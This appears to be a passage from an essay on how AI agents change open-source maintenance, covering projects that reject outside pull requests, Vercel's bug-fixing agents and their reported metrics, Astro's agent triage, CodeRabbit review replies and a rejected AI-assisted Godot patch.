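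An agent could take the place of a conversation that the maintainer would have enjoyed, even if it sent only a single concise and correct pull request. This differs from the noise that Wessel and colleagues' interviewees complained about, which projects can reduce by having bots send fewer or shorter messages.

### Projects that prefer their own agents

*PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes two projects whose maintainers use agents heavily but no longer accept outsiders' pull requests: tldraw, a toolkit for building whiteboard apps, and Flue, a framework for building agents. The maintainers refuse these pull requests partly because AI usually wrote them, and have their own agents write the changes instead.

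Lars Grammel, an engineer at the software company Vercel, said that his team learns to trust a particular agent with particular instructions after seeing it repeatedly fix one kind of bug. They can't do that with a stranger's agent, because they don't know its model or instructions. The people Erlenhov and colleagues interviewed had similar conditions for trusting the rule-based bots at their companies, so their finding seems to carry over well to AI agents.

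Grammel works on Vercel's AI SDK, an open-source toolkit for building AI applications. By late June 2026, the project had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. Vercel set up separate agents to reproduce bugs, fix them and review the fixes. Four weeks later, the company reported that the agents were writing 25–35% of merged pull requests and closing 70–80% of issues.

The share of merged pull requests is more informative than the closure rate, because it counts changes that the project used. A high closure rate could mean that the agents solved most problems or that they dismissed many reports. A stale bot with a short timer could close just as many issues without fixing anything. Vercel could make its result much more convincing by reporting how many people reopened their issues or filed them again.

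### What happens to contributors

When a project's agents sort issues and write fixes, outsiders mostly become reporters and testers. In the web framework Astro, agents try to reproduce each reported bug, propose a fix, and ask the reporter to check that it works before a maintainer looks at it. Fred Schott, who created Astro and Flue, told MacManus that for five years issues had arrived faster than the team could handle them, and that this had changed within six months.

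For someone who only wants a bug fixed, this is clearly better than waiting 60 days for a stale warning. But it may disadvantage people who want to join the project, because Flue automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion. The idea is kept, but the contributor loses the chance to have their own code merged. Schott says the team is still working out how to bring people into the project from there.

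Contributors' accounts are scarce. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examines developers' replies to CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer that comments on pull requests. In one example, CodeRabbit reported a critical bug that would make a program load pages endlessly, and the developer explained why it wasn't a problem. In another, it offered to shorten some tests, but the developer thought they were already readable. These developers could explain their decisions to CodeRabbit, but a reply to a stale bot only restarts its timer. A newcomer might not realize that a "critical" warning was wrong, though, and might waste time trying to fix working code.

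De Icaza has also been a contributor himself, offering the game engine Godot a small fix that his team had already used in production. He disclosed that AI had helped, and the project rejected the fix under its AI rules. It was one of about 60 to 80 improvements in his team's own copy of Godot, and he says that teams like his now keep such patches to themselves. Keeping a separate copy of a large project used to take so much work that contributors had a strong reason to put up with slow reviews and unwelcome rules. De Icaza finds that AI has made keeping a separate copy trivial, so a project that turns away experienced contributors may lose their fixes without hearing a complaint.
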